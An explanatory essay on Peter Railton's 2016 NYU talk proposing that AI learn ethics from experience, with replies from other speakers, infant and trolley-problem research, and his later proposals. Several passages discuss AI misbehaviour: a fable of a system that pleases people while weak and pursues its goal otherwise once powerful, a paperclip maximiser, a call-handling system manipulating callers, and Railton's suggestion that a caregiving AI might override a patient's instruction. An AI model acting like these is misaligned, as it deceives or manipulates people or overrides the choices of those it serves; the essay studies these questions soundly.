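# Peter Railton's case for moral learning in AI: the 2016 NYU talk and what followed

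## What did Railton argue at the NYU conference, and what did other speakers think?

Peter Railton is a philosopher at the University of Michigan who works mainly on ethics and the philosophy of mind. He is a moral realist, meaning he thinks some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's opinion of them. In October 2016 he gave a talk in New York, "Machine Morality: Building or Learning?", in which he proposed that engineers ask how to build robots that can learn ethics instead of how to build ethics into robots. He called this moral learning, by which he meant acquiring, through experience, the ability to evaluate situations, actions, agents and outcomes ethically, and to act on the evaluation.

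Railton spoke at a conference at New York University on 14 and 15 October. The university's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness and its Center for Bioethics hosted it, and three NYU philosophers, Ned Block, David Chalmers and S. Matthew Liao, organised it. Their announcement, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), listed among its questions whether it is "possible or desirable to build moral principles into AI systems". Liao chaired a two-hour session on that question, "Building Morality into Machines", on the Friday afternoon. Railton, whose talk disputed the session's title, is listed third in the programme, after Stephen Wolfram, the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, and Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at IBM and the University of Padova.

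### Two older approaches to machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make computer systems take ethical considerations into account when they act. Wendell Wallach, a Yale bioethicist who also spoke at the conference, had made an early attempt to survey the field in *Moral Machines*, a book he wrote with Colin Allen. The field's two broad strategies were to write principles into a system and to have it learn from examples.

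A programmer can build ethics into an AI system by choosing principles, such as a ban on deception or an instruction to minimise total harm, and coding the system to check its options against them. This approach is attractive because anyone can read the rules. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the chapter that grew out of the talk, gives two reasons to expect trouble. First, philosophers still disagree about the fundamental principles. Second, even if they agreed, someone or something would still have to judge what counts as a harm in a particular case, how large it is, and whether circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. W. D. Ross's list of duties, the ethical theory Railton thinks is closest to Western common sense, has no strict rule for resolving conflicts between duties, so Ross relied on intuition.

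A programmer who relies on examples collects cases, asks people for a verdict on each, and trains the system to give the same verdicts. Nobody has to state a principle. But the system inherits the mistakes people made in their verdicts, and it may learn a surface feature that happens to correlate with the right answer.

Value alignment, a term that was spreading in 2016, means making an AI system's aims and behavior fit human values or intentions. It can draw on written rules or examples, and much of the work involves inferring what people want from what they say and choose.

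Railton's proposal is also a kind of learning from experience. His learner builds a general model of the world and the people in it, and its ability to evaluate is supposed to develop from that model rather than from copying the verdicts in labelled cases.

### The argument, step by step

Railton started from recent progress in AI. Engineers once designed the features that vision programs looked for, and linguists wrote grammars for language programs. By 2016, many-layered neural networks were learning such things from data, with each layer building on patterns found by the layer below. In the abstract that NYU printed, Railton concludes that such systems "seem capable of learning most of the content and structure" of perceptual features, causal models and grammars. *Moral Learning* (Railton 2017), which went online six weeks before the conference, cites AlphaGo, which beat a world-class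 Go player, and the program that learned to play Atari video games.

This was a fair reading of the evidence at the time for perceptual features, but an optimistic one for causal models. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, told the same conference that deep-learning programs could not really learn on their own, because they still needed people to tell them when they were right. The NYU psychologist Gary Marcus said that any teenager could tell the good guys from the bad guys in a film, but a computer in 2016 could not. John Horgan reported both remarks in Scientific American's *How Would AI Cover an AI Conference?*

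Railton then turned to human infants. Many psychologists had held that a child must be born with a language module, a specialised mental mechanism that supplies knowledge of one domain. Their main reason was the "poverty of the stimulus", the claim that children hear too little language, and get too little instruction, to work out a grammar from scratch. Railton answers that a grammar module would handle only a small part of learning a language. Before using it, an infant would have to pick speech out of the surrounding noise, divide it into repeatable units although every voice is different, and work out what adults are referring to. An infant who can learn all that with hardly any instruction may be able to learn the grammar too. Railton thinks the same is true of causal understanding and of theory of mind, the ability to represent what others want, believe, see and feel, and he cites much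 developmental research in support.

He thinks infants start with priors, which are expectations or dispositions that experience can revise. The notion comes from Bayesian probability, where a learner multiplies its confidence in each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted what just happened, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose a child who knows nothing about a stranger starts out 80 percent confident that the stranger is reliable at naming things. Suppose also that reliable people get a name wrong one time in twenty, and unreliable people half the time. The stranger now calls a cup a shoe. "Reliable" gets a weight of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and "unreliable" a weight of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the child's confidence drops to 0.04/0.14, or about 29 percent. A second mistake takes it below 4 percent, so two errors are enough to overturn the child's trusting prior.

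The first two steps concern facts, and the third brings in value. Railton says brain research indicates that animals and people learn how good or bad things are and use what they have learned to try out actions in imagination. His best illustration is rats in a maze. When a rat that has explored the maze comes to a fork, activity in its mental map runs ahead down each arm before the rat moves, apparently because it is comparing possible futures. While the rat rests, the map activity can even trace short cuts it has never taken.

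Railton then turned to empathy. To plan for next year, a person has to give weight to feelings they do not have now, and on Railton's account, which he takes from David Hume, people do this by simulating those feelings. They can simulate other people's feelings in the same way. The result is a non-egocentric representation, a model of how things stand, or how good they are, that does not depend on the learner's own position or interests. A street map is similarly non-egocentric about space, unlike the direction "second left from here".

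This step seems to me the most open to objection, at least as applied to machines. A good fraudster simulates his victims' hopes and fears very well and uses what he learns against them. Hume's answer is that the simulation itself moves humans, because vividly imagining another person's pain is already somewhat painful. The same may not happen in a machine, but Railton later argued that a machine could do without the feeling as long as it gave weight to other people's goals for their own sake.

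If the pieces are in place, the question for engineers becomes what priors a machine needs, what capacities it needs to respond to experience, and what kinds of experience would make it more reliable at moral evaluation. Railton did not claim to have the answers, and he allowed that we "may be a long way from full implementation". But he thought people could no longer ignore the need for a partial version, because autonomous and semi-autonomous systems were already taking on a larger role in their lives. The abstract does not specify what a partial version could do.

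Learning something means getting it right, so without agreement about what is right, it is hard to know whether a machine has learned ethics or just somebody's opinions. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Thomas Nagel raised the underlying difficulty from the audience, saying that thousands of years of inquiry into ethics have produced profound disagreement, so automating it might prove elusive. Railton had already given a partial answer in the article. Rival moral theories share standards for what counts as a moral evaluation: it should be impartial, general and consistent, rest on no one's special authority, guide thought and action, and treat harm and benefit to those affected as mattering in themselves. A researcher can check whether a learner is coming to meet those standards without first deciding between Kant and Mill. This tests whether a machine has taken up a moral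 point of view, but it does not settle the cases where people who share that point of view still disagree.

### The other speakers

Wolfram agreed with Railton that short lists of principles will fail, but for a different reason. He argued that many programs are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them, so any set of constraints on them will have unintended consequences. In *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, the transcript of his talk, he proposed a detailed "AI Constitution" written in a symbolic language where a word like "eat" has one exact meaning that a computer can work with. He saw no ultimately right answer about what the constitution should aim at, since our goals come from our biology and history. A moral realist will not like that, but Railton's proposal could still work, because a machine might learn historically contingent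 values as easily as any others. The practical disagreement is over how much people can write down. Wolfram perhaps conceded more on this point than he intended, because he expected to need machine learning to turn sensor output into symbols. If the constitution forbids harm, some learned component has to recognise harm when it happens, which is the competence Railton wanted to explain.

Rossi wanted decision-support systems that people could trust, and thought this required embedding ethical principles, social norms and professional codes in them. She suggested starting with the existing mathematics of preferences. A preference model ranks the available actions, and so does an ethical theory, so perhaps one framework could represent both. She said it was not yet clear how to combine the two rankings, either for one person or for a group. On Railton's view the difficulty starts earlier, because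 a system can rank "breaking a confidence" below "causing a delay" only if it can tell that a given action would break a confidence.

Wallach complained that engineers were dropping the languages of ethics in favour of "value alignment", much as Enlightenment writers dropped "soul" for "self". He granted that moral philosophy had never produced a clear procedure for making moral judgments, and that this was part of why engineers had lost patience with it, but he wanted people to consider what they would lose. Railton's view supports his concern, because harm, fairness and trustworthiness are more than things people happen to prefer, and a system that tracked only preferences could miss them. Wallach also noted that a few AI theorists had begun to doubt whether logic without emotion can be fully sensitive to human values, which fits the role Railton gave empathy.

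Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, came closest to Railton's optimism. He took two premises from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The first is that nobody can hardwire a complex final goal, so a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, must work out what its own goals are. The second is that software minds can copy themselves and swap memories, so there are no sharp lines between these minds or their goals. Petersen inferred that a superintelligence's reasoning would lean towards impartiality. He thinks a mind that works out what to aim at, while giving other agents' aims their due, is plausibly already doing ethics. I doubt that the second premise reaches far enough, because humans cannot swap memories with anyone, so the line between us and software minds stays sharp. Railton's version has the advantage that the learner deals with people from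 the start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, thought that the choice of values was not yet the main problem. He notes in *AI Alignment* that his talk was a shorter version of one he had given at Stanford in May. At Stanford he asked whether someone who could specify the preferences of an arbitrarily powerful agent could get it to put one strawberry on a plate safely. *The AI Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) treats this as an open research problem. A rich ethical target would be harder still. One such target is what humanity would mostly agree on wanting if it knew more and thought faster, which *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), among the notes for the NYU talk, describes as a goal for "the second AI ever built". So he and Railton disagree about the order of work. They also disagree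 about what good conduct would show. The same notes refer to a fable about a system that has the goal of making people smile. While it is weak it does this by pleasing them, and once it is powerful it finds other ways. A machine that behaved well throughout its "childhood" could have learned the wrong thing in the same way, and nothing in Railton's abstract rules this out.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called for a fundamental reorientation of the field towards "provably beneficial" systems. In his work from those years, the machine starts out unsure of what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. In the 2020 chapter, Railton also wants machines to hold the goals we give them somewhat in doubt, but he disagrees with making preferences the target. He points out that children do not simply align themselves with the adults around them, and that by three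 or four they will object to a rule they think harmful or unfair. Russell's approach offers the hope of a guarantee, while Railton's offers no theorem, only a kind of competence that we would have to judge from conduct, much as we judge each other's.

### From the talk to the book

The Friday session ended with a panel discussion. Wolfram lists some of the questions he got after his own talk, including how an AI could navigate contradictions in human ethical systems. The written record of the response to Railton is a note at the end of his 2020 chapter, where he thanks participants in the conference for "very helpful discussions" but does not record who objected to what. He names Block, Chalmers, Liao, LeCun, Russell, Wallach, Wolfram and Bostrom, the NYU philosopher Paul Boghossian, and Vasant Dhar, an NYU data scientist who had spoken about self-driving cars.

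Railton continued working on the idea in a January 2018 talk in Montreal, *Moral Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. The abstract is more specific about what a machine would have to evaluate: helpfulness, harm, knowledgeability and trustworthiness. Liao, who had chaired the Friday session, then edited *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2020), and Railton's paper became its first chapter.

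By then Railton had better evidence for his opening step. The chapter cites BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, as a sign that a system can pick up the structure of a language by learning to predict text, without its makers giving it a grammar. He also stated the goal more firmly. He now called it apt responsiveness, which means reliably detecting the ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm, intent or need, and responding to them appropriately. In New York he had left open a question about priors, and he now suggested that a learner might need little more to begin with than curiosity and default trust, which is a readiness to rely on its own faculties and on other people before it has proof that they are reliable.

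## What is the evidence that people learn ethics without being taught rules?

If children are born with little more than curiosity and default trust, the rest must come from experience. Railton offers two kinds of evidence that it does: research on infants and young children, and polls he has taken in his ethics lectures at the University of Michigan. Few people would deny that children become fairly competent moral judges with much less instruction than they get in, say, arithmetic. But this may be because they learn ethics from experience or because they have much of it from birth.

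### From predicting sounds to predicting people

Linguists faced the same choice over grammar. Those who relied on the poverty of the stimulus argument concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because learning by association seemed too weak to get them from the sentences they hear to new ones.

Railton thinks this underrates association. A probabilistic learner predicts what comes next, compares the prediction with what happens, and adjusts. For example, speech has no reliable pauses between words, but some syllables predict the next better than others. In "pretty baby", the second syllable of "pretty" very often follows the first, but almost anything can follow the second. A learner who tracks only how well each syllable predicts the next can therefore find the ends of words where predictability drops. Railton cites a 1998 experiment by Richard Aslin, Jenny Saffran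 and Elissa Newport in which 8-month-olds computed conditional probabilities of this kind. Because speech is highly structured, a learner who represents that structure will predict better than one who memorises strings, so learning to predict favours abstract, layered models.

This undercuts the argument that grammar must be innate, but it doesn't show that children actually learn grammar this way. Finding words falls far short of learning grammar, and the language programs Railton cites as further support train on far more language than any child hears.

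Railton applies the same reasoning to people. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem", a result in control theory, holds that the most efficient regulator of a system must use a model of it. An infant who wants feeding has to regulate the adults around her, and what they do depends on what they want and believe, so a good model of them must include goals and beliefs. By nine months infants can infer someone's goal from their behaviour. Between twelve and sixteen months they relate means to goals, follow another person's attention and work out what a word or gesture refers to. Later they understand that other people's desires can differ from their own, then that beliefs can differ too, and eventually that others can hold false beliefs and hide their feelings. An infant may begin by using her own mind as a model for others, but this gives wrong predictions whenever the other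 person differs from her, and those errors push her towards representing other minds separately from her own.

An infant takes a step towards ethics when she has to decide whom to learn from. An adult who is affectionate to her may still be bad at opening boxes, so it helps to watch how adults behave in dealings that don't involve her. Railton says infants do this and choose whom to imitate partly on the basis of what they see, whatever their personal attachments. Their evaluations are non-egocentric, in that they represent a person as competent or helpful and not merely as nice to them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), a podcast interview with a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, he calls such representations "quasi-moral" and says infants build them because they are useful for learning.

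The chapter offers thin support for two important steps, the claim about choosing whom to learn from and the claim that infants use situational cues to tell deliberate acts from accidents by the end of their first year. For both, it cites a single manuscript by Melissa Koenig, Valerie Tiberius and Kiley Hamlin, which was unpublished at the time. Railton has stronger evidence for a link between understanding minds and behaving well later on. Candida Peterson and colleagues found that a child's theory of mind predicts how well she gets on with her peers, including how she copes with conflict and welcomes newcomers, even after they controlled for other abilities.

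### Why trust has to come first

An infant cannot check whether her memory is reliable without remembering something. Any test of her faculties uses her faculties, so if she waited for proof before relying on them, she would never form a belief. Railton concludes that she has to rely on them by default. She then forms definite expectations, some of them fail, and she learns from the failures when to be more careful. Railton compares this initial reliance to cooperating on the first move of a game, before the other player has shown what he will do.

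He says the same of other people, but low initial trust alone would not stop a child from learning. Suppose the child who heard a cup called a shoe starts out only 10 percent confident that the stranger is reliable, instead of 80, with the same error rates, and the stranger now gets the names right. Each correct name multiplies the odds on "reliable" by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so four correct names raise her confidence to about 59 percent. A distrustful child stays ignorant because she neither asks the stranger anything nor listens to the answers. The argument therefore supports a readiness to act as if people were reliable more than it supports any particular initial level of confidence.

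Railton extends this to cooperation. He reports that human two-year-olds solve problems alone about as well as chimpanzees of the same age, but that the children can also work with someone on a task with separate roles and then share the proceeds, which even adult chimpanzees do not do spontaneously. Language depends on the same disposition, because people would stop listening to each other if speakers were not usually sincere.

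### Helping strangers and refusing orders

Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that children in their second year will try to help an adult who has failed at something, even when the adult is a stranger and no one encourages them or offers a reward. Toddlers who have completed a task with a new partner also share what they gained from it.

Children who help unprompted in the laboratory may still have been taught to help. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system*, a 2024 review, reports that young children around the world are keen to help with chores, but it also links early helping to encouragement and praise from caregivers early in the second year. A parent who praises a child for handing over a clothes peg is doing some teaching without stating a rule. This fits Railton's view that experience matters but weakens his view that children are largely autonomous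 learners.

Railton's best evidence for autonomy comes from slightly older children. He asks listeners to imagine a substitute teacher who tells children that in her classroom they raise their hands before they speak, and they do it. If she tells them instead to jab a pencil into the child next to them before they speak, three- and four-year-olds will refuse. Asked why, they will say that it would hurt the other child, not that it isn't how things are done here. The example illustrates a finding by Elliot Turiel, Judith Smetana and others that children this young, across a range of cultures, resist an authority's rule when they think it harmful or unfair. Children of the same age also share their winnings to make up for an unfair distribution, and try to stop one person from wronging another.

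By three, most children have heard "don't hurt your sister" many times. Railton replied to the Future of Life Institute interviewer that some societies give children very little moral instruction and the children acquire these capacities anyway. Even if adults did teach them that hurting is wrong, the children in these studies apply the idea against an adult who has every appearance of authority, which they could not do if they had only learned to obey. The refusals don't show whether the concern about harm came from experience or was innate.

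Railton admits that social learning can also have bad effects. As infants become more sophisticated, they come to favour what is familiar, and later the people they take to belong to their own group. He doubts that this is innate, and thinks shared activities can counteract it. But if children learn concern for others from the people around them, they can also learn from those people to limit that concern.

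### Do babies already prefer helpers?

In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the book that contains Railton's chapter, the University of Kansas philosopher John Symons notes that psychologists have found some moral sensitivity in newborns, and what look like moral judgments in babies before culture has had much chance to influence them. He thinks Railton wants machines to learn as people traditionally believed babies did, by conforming to their community. That is not quite fair to Railton, whose favourite example is a child refusing to conform. Still, if babies evaluate people before they have had time to learn how, experience contributes less to moral judgment than Railton suggests.

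The best-known evidence of this kind is a 2007 study by Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Infants watched a character try and fail to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When offered a choice between the second and third characters, most infants reached for the helper. The ManyBabies network later repeated the experiment with hundreds of infants in dozens of laboratories. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports evidence against the preference, at least in the hill version. Either the effect is weaker than people had thought, or it appears later, or it does not exist.

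*Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, a meta-analysis prompted by the failed replication, still puts the preference for the kinder character at 64 percent (95 percent confidence interval 61 to 68), where chance would give 50. It combines 181 effect sizes from 4,036 infants up to 32 months old and covers comforting and fair sharing as well as helping. Studies with larger samples reported smaller effects, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished, though the meta-analysis found no sign of publication bias. A modest average preference is probably real, but the hill experiment is now weak evidence for it.

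Because of the failure, Railton and his innatist opponents both lose some support for the claim that infants judge third parties early, but a preference that appears late would suit a learning theory like his rather well. The meta-analysis fits his view less well, because the preference it found was largely stable across age, and a preference built by experience ought to grow.

A newer experiment tests how well infants cope with mixed evidence. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed infants puppet plays over Zoom in which one puppet returned a lost ball and another took it away. Eleven-month-olds looked longer at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. When each puppet acted one way four times and the other way once, the results were mixed, and infants showed no sign of a preference if the odd act came first.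 One odd act would make little difference to an ideal probabilistic learner. Suppose friendly puppets help 80 percent of the time and unfriendly ones 20 percent. Each helpful act then multiplies the odds that a puppet is friendly by four, and each unhelpful act divides them by four, so four helpful acts and one unhelpful act, in any order, turn even odds into 64 to 1. The 11-month-olds did not yet respond like such a learner. An earlier study that Woo and colleagues describe did find that children of 15 to 18 months prefer the more helpful of two inconsistent characters, as one would expect if the skill develops gradually.

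The hardest finding for a pure learning account comes from five-day-old babies. Geraci, Surian and colleagues, in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), showed newborns two looping animations side by side. In one, a ball helped another ball up a slope, and in the other, a ball pushed another down. The babies looked on average for 45.6 seconds at the helping and 30.1 seconds at the hindering. When the ball being pushed was inert, so that there was nobody to help, they showed no significant overall preference. A preregistered repeat of the social version gave 45.2 and 28.2 seconds. Each group had only 18 babies, which is a reason for caution after ManyBabies. The researchers also allow that the response may be social without being moral, and looking longer at something does not show approval of it.

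If the finding holds up, it is compatible with Railton's view. He never said that infants start with nothing, and a baby who likes watching cooperation will get plenty of useful data about it. But he would have to add that preference to his list of priors, alongside curiosity and default trust, and an engineer who followed him would have to build it in.

### Trolley problems in the lecture hall

Railton's other evidence concerns adults' intuitions, which are quick judgments that feel compelling although the person making them cannot explain where they come from. For years he has given undergraduates trolley problems, which they answer confidentially on wireless keypads. In each problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you do something that kills one other person. In Switch, you pull a lever that diverts the trolley to a sidetrack where one man is working. In Footbridge, you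 push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Loop is like Switch, except that the sidetrack rejoins the main line, so the trolley would still reach the five if the man's body did not stop it.

Railton added two cases. In Beckon, a large man stands across the track and cannot see the trolley. If you beckon to him, he will step in front of it and stop it. In Wave, you stand down the line from the five workers and wave them off the track. Another worker standing beside the track sees you and steps in the same direction, onto the track, and the trolley kills him.

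Railton also asked students how they would feel about a roommate who had acted in each case.

| Case | Verdict | Trust in a roommate who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | About 80% would pull the lever | Mostly unchanged |
| Loop | About 80% would pull the lever | Mostly unchanged |
| Wave | 70–90% would wave | Mostly unchanged |
| Footbridge | About 75% would not push | Lower for 70–80%, higher for about 5% |
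| Beckon | 60–70% would not beckon | Much as in Footbridge |

People have judged Switch and Footbridge differently since the 1970s, while opinion on interracial marriage and women's roles has changed enormously. The leading psychological explanation is a dual-process theory associated with Joshua Greene. According to this theory, the thought of killing a man with your own muscles triggers a fast emotional reaction. The thought of pulling a lever does not, so people reason more slowly and compare the number of deaths. On this view, the emotional reaction explains the Footbridge verdict but does little to justify it, and some dual-process theorists say we should discount the verdict.

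Beckon is a problem for this theory because most students still refuse, even though the man is some distance away and you never touch him. They also can't be objecting to a gesture that lures someone to his death, because a gesture does that in Wave and most of them approve.

Railton's explanation is that students imagine the kind of person who would do such a thing, and ask whether they could trust or be that person. He asked them how they would feel when visiting the dead man's family. For Switch, Loop and Wave, they mostly expected regret and guilt, with some hope that the family might understand. For Footbridge and Beckon, they expected regret and shame, and shame suggests they think others would see a defect of character. Personality research gives him some support. People who say "push" score higher on average for psychopathy and lower for altruism, although Paul Conway and colleagues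 found in 2018 that such verdicts also reflect concern for the greater good.

The polls have limits, and Railton calls them "suggestive only". He ran them on his own ethics students, without controls, and reports typical percentages but no sample sizes. He also displayed the results on a screen during the lecture, so students may have known how the class voted on one question before answering the next.

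The trust answers also don't show which judgment came first. About as many students trust the pusher less as say he should not push, which is what we would see if they first judged the act wrong and then thought less of whoever did it. Railton's reading requires that their view of the person shape their judgment of the act. He cites studies by Chandra Sripada and by Eric Uhlmann and colleagues in which people's impression of the agent seems to mediate their verdict on the act, and these support his reading better than the polls do.

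The older principle that one may not use a person as a means also fits four of the five cases. In Footbridge and Beckon the man's body is the means of saving the five, while in Switch and Wave they would survive just as well if he were not there. Only Loop counts against the principle, and Railton himself notes work by Matthew Liao and colleagues suggesting that verdicts on Loop may depend on which cases people see first. If his students had just answered Switch, that may account for some of the 80 percent.

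### The best reply for two processes

Railton had already attacked the idea of an emotional alarm in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014). There he argued that the affective system, the part of the mind that attaches value to things, is a flexible learning system rather than a set of fixed reactions. He continued the argument in *Moral Learning*, an article in the journal Cognition. Meta-analyses of brain imaging now find that moral judgment relies heavily on the default network, a set of regions that people also use to remember, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking. This fits his view that there is no separate moral module, though he thinks it is too early for a definite picture. The overlap also doesn't show how people acquired the ability to make moral judgments.

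A dual-process theorist can drop the claim about muscular force and still hold that there are two processes. In later versions of the theory the fast response is "model-free": a person stores a value for each kind of action, based on how such actions have turned out before, and relies on it without working out what the action would do this time. Luring someone into danger has usually turned out badly, so it can trigger the fast response at any distance, while waving people out of danger has usually turned out well. The theorist can then accept Railton's claim that the intuition is learned and use it against him. In ordinary life a person who lures a man in front of a vehicle is almost never saving five others, so the verdict on Beckon may come from a method of learning that needs little computation, applied to a case it was never trained on.

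Railton's best evidence is that students' reactions change with the situation. He told the Future of Life Institute that in some of his cases, where defending against a terrorist attack requires pushing someone to a grisly death, students approve and say they would have more trust in a person who did it. A fixed value attached to pushing people to their deaths would not by itself produce different reactions, although slower reasoning might overrule it. Even if Railton is right about how people form moral intuitions, those intuitions could still be wrong. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, accepts that sophisticated learning produces our intuitions but maintains that philosophers who appeal to them must still give reasons to trust them.

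### Taking the agent away

If thoughts about character explain the trolley verdicts, people should judge a case without an agent differently. Railton asked students about two rules for a self-driving car with one passenger. One rule has the car swerve to avoid five people in a crosswalk, killing a bystander on a walkway. Every year, between 70 and 80 percent approved. The other has the car swerve into a concrete wall, killing the passenger. Only 35 percent approved when he first asked, but approval rose to 65 percent over several years.

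Railton suggests that students at first treated the car as a kind of person and later thought about general rules, which give no special weight to the passenger. Publicity about self-driving cars, or different students, could also have changed the figure. But approval of the second rule also rose within a single term as the class discussed it. The trolley verdicts barely changed despite just as much discussion, so pressure from the teacher is unlikely to be the full explanation. In the first years, the asymmetry appeared even though the case had no agent, which Railton explains by supposing that students imagined one. He could test this by asking students how far they would trust the people who wrote each rule.

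## How would a machine learn ethics, and could we trust it?

Railton's students judge a trolley case by drawing on years of experience with other people. A machine would also need some kind of experience, and Railton sketches where it might come from in the last part of his 2020 chapter. He admits to having "no expertise" in how this would work in practice, and he goes into far more detail about what a machine should experience than about how to build it.

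### What the machine starts with and what it practises

Railton argued against programming in principles mainly because philosophers disagree about them and applying them takes a great deal of judgment. He thinks a long list of modest rules would give engineers only rules of thumb, because situations vary too much. In *2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*, the outline of three talks he gave at Oxford, Railton (2022) says more simply that nobody has an "ethical algorithm" to program.

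He also rejects aligning a machine with the preferences of whoever is nearby, because those people may want something cruel or foolish. Averaging over a whole population doesn't solve this, he told the Future of Life Institute, because the average view two or three centuries ago was very different from ours and in some ways worse. People use moral criticism to correct their preferences, and a machine that only tracked preferences would have no way to correct them. This is a good objection to copying what people want now, but a weaker one to more careful targets, such as what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster.

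Railton would give the machine three priors. The first is curiosity, a motive to learn that goes beyond any particular purpose. A curious learner is bothered when its expectations fail, even if the failure does it no harm, and it responds by paying closer attention instead of expecting less. The second is default trust, and the third is a readiness to cooperate before the other party has shown it will do the same.

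Training would begin with the machine watching people and other machines for many hours and trying to predict the next instant, then the next second, then the next minute. Longer predictions require different knowledge. A hand's current motion is usually enough to predict where it will be in a tenth of a second, but to predict what the person will do over the next minute, it helps to know that she is thirsty or that she is fetching a cup for someone else.

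Railton then suggests adversarial training, a technique in which one system improves by trying to fool another. A machine and some humans would each predict what people will do, or tell a believable story about them, and a judge would try to pick out the machine's work. Finally, the machine would serve as an apprentice or partner in shared tasks. A self-driving car, for example, could learn to get through a crowded parking lot during the holidays, which takes both forcefulness and deference.

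Railton thinks some of this learning is already happening under other names, since a system that handles customers' complaints or tutors students has to work out what people need. But how the system learns to respond to those needs depends on what its owner rewards. If a company rewards it for ending calls quickly, it may use what it has learned about callers to get them off the phone.

### Concern without feeling

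In the 2016 talk, Railton used empathy to explain how a learner moves from predicting people to caring about them. By 2020 he had replaced empathy with a process that a machine could carry out without feelings. It would infer other people's internal states from their behavior and give weight to their goals, for their own sake, when comparing possible actions. He compares this to a translation program, which might render a French line about "les neiges d'antan" as "the snows of yesteryear", rather than the clumsier "snows of previous years", without feeling any nostalgia.

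In a 2022 interview for the University of Oxford, Railton gives the example of automated fishing boats. If each boat values only its own catch, the boats will overfish. If each also places some value on how the others do, they can learn to fish sustainably.

A designer can't assume that a little concern for others will produce decent behavior. Suppose two fishing boats each earn 3 if both hold back and 1 if both overfish. If only one overfishes, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose also that each boat maximizes its own earnings plus *w* times the other's. When its partner holds back, a boat scores 3 + 3*w* by holding back and 5 by overfishing, so it holds back only if *w* is more than two-thirds. A boat that gives its partner's earnings half the weight of its own still overfishes, since that scores 5 rather than 4.5. A smaller *w* can be enough when boats meet repeatedly, because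 a boat that overfishes now may lose its partner's cooperation later.

Railton's machine gives weight to others' goals, unlike a fraudster, who models his victims well but gives their goals none. Whether we could trust the machine therefore depends largely on where that weight comes from.

### Does intelligence bring ethics with it?

Railton's most ambitious answer is that a machine's ethics may come with general intelligence. He proposes a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to ethically relevant features. If these two abilities develop together, removing the second would seriously damage the system's general ability to solve problems, whereas someone could remove an ethics component added to a finished mind and leave the rest intact.

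Railton's psychological evidence comes from research on psychopaths. It finds that, contrary to their popular image, they have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. They also have trouble keeping to long-term plans and relationships. This is weak support for a claim about machines. One underlying problem, such as poor attention, could make a person both callous and imprudent, so a machine with excellent attention might be callous without being imprudent.

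Railton grants that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be intelligent and successful, but replies that they exploit a community of inquirers that other people sustain. In trust games, Machiavellian people are more likely to choose the strategy economists call rational. But no known human society is predominantly disposed to choose it, and the communities that work together best depart from it most. Railton compares imagined self-driving cars that share their driving data with others that each keep their data to gain an advantage. He argues that the cars that share will learn to drive safely much faster.

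The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom defends in *Superintelligence*, appears to contradict this. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, where intelligence means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. His best-known example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. It could know exactly what hurts people but consider this only when they might get in its way.

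Strictly, both men could be right, because Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible and Railton's is about which abilities tend to develop together. But apt responsiveness involves both detecting things like harm, need and deceit and responding to them appropriately, and Railton's evidence mostly supports only the detecting. A system that deals with people must detect these things. The paperclip maker detects them too, and its failure to respond appropriately doesn't make it any worse at solving problems. The argument about communities gives the paperclip maker a reason to keep a community going only while the community is useful to it.

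In the second Oxford lecture, Railton says it is never clear to him why a very intelligent system would want to dominate others when it could accomplish more by working with them. Whether it could accomplish more depends on how much the others have to offer, and he acknowledges that the usual arguments for cooperation apply to agents of roughly equal power. A historical example in his third lecture also counts against him. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, hoped that absolute rulers would see that governing reasonably served them better than oppression. They ignored the advice and impoverished their realms, as Railton says, and they were probably not all stupid.

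Railton has another argument that doesn't need the root connection. A system with goals has a reason to preserve them, because it can't achieve goals it has lost. If a superintelligence grew out of a cooperative system, it would therefore try to keep its cooperative motives. But in the same lecture he imagines a benevolent superintelligence in 1970 that used all its power to maximise well-being as people then understood it. Homosexuality still counted as a mental disorder, so the system would have acted on that mistake, and by preserving its goals it would have preserved the mistake too. Railton therefore needs a machine that keeps its concern for people while continuing to revise its idea of what is good for them, and he doesn't explain how to build one.

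### Should a machine keep a patient's secret?

Railton's machine would need some independence from the people it serves. He gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a system that looks after an elderly person. One of her vital signs shows a problem, and she tells the system not to report it. She may not like people having this information, or she may fear that the doctor will prescribe something she doesn't want.

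A system built to satisfy her preferences would not tell the doctor, while one with a rule to report every abnormal reading would call the doctor even if the reading was trivial. Railton wants the system to consider whether it should keep this kind of thing from a doctor, given that her preference may not be in her best interest. He accepts that it could get this wrong, but says it could learn from the result.

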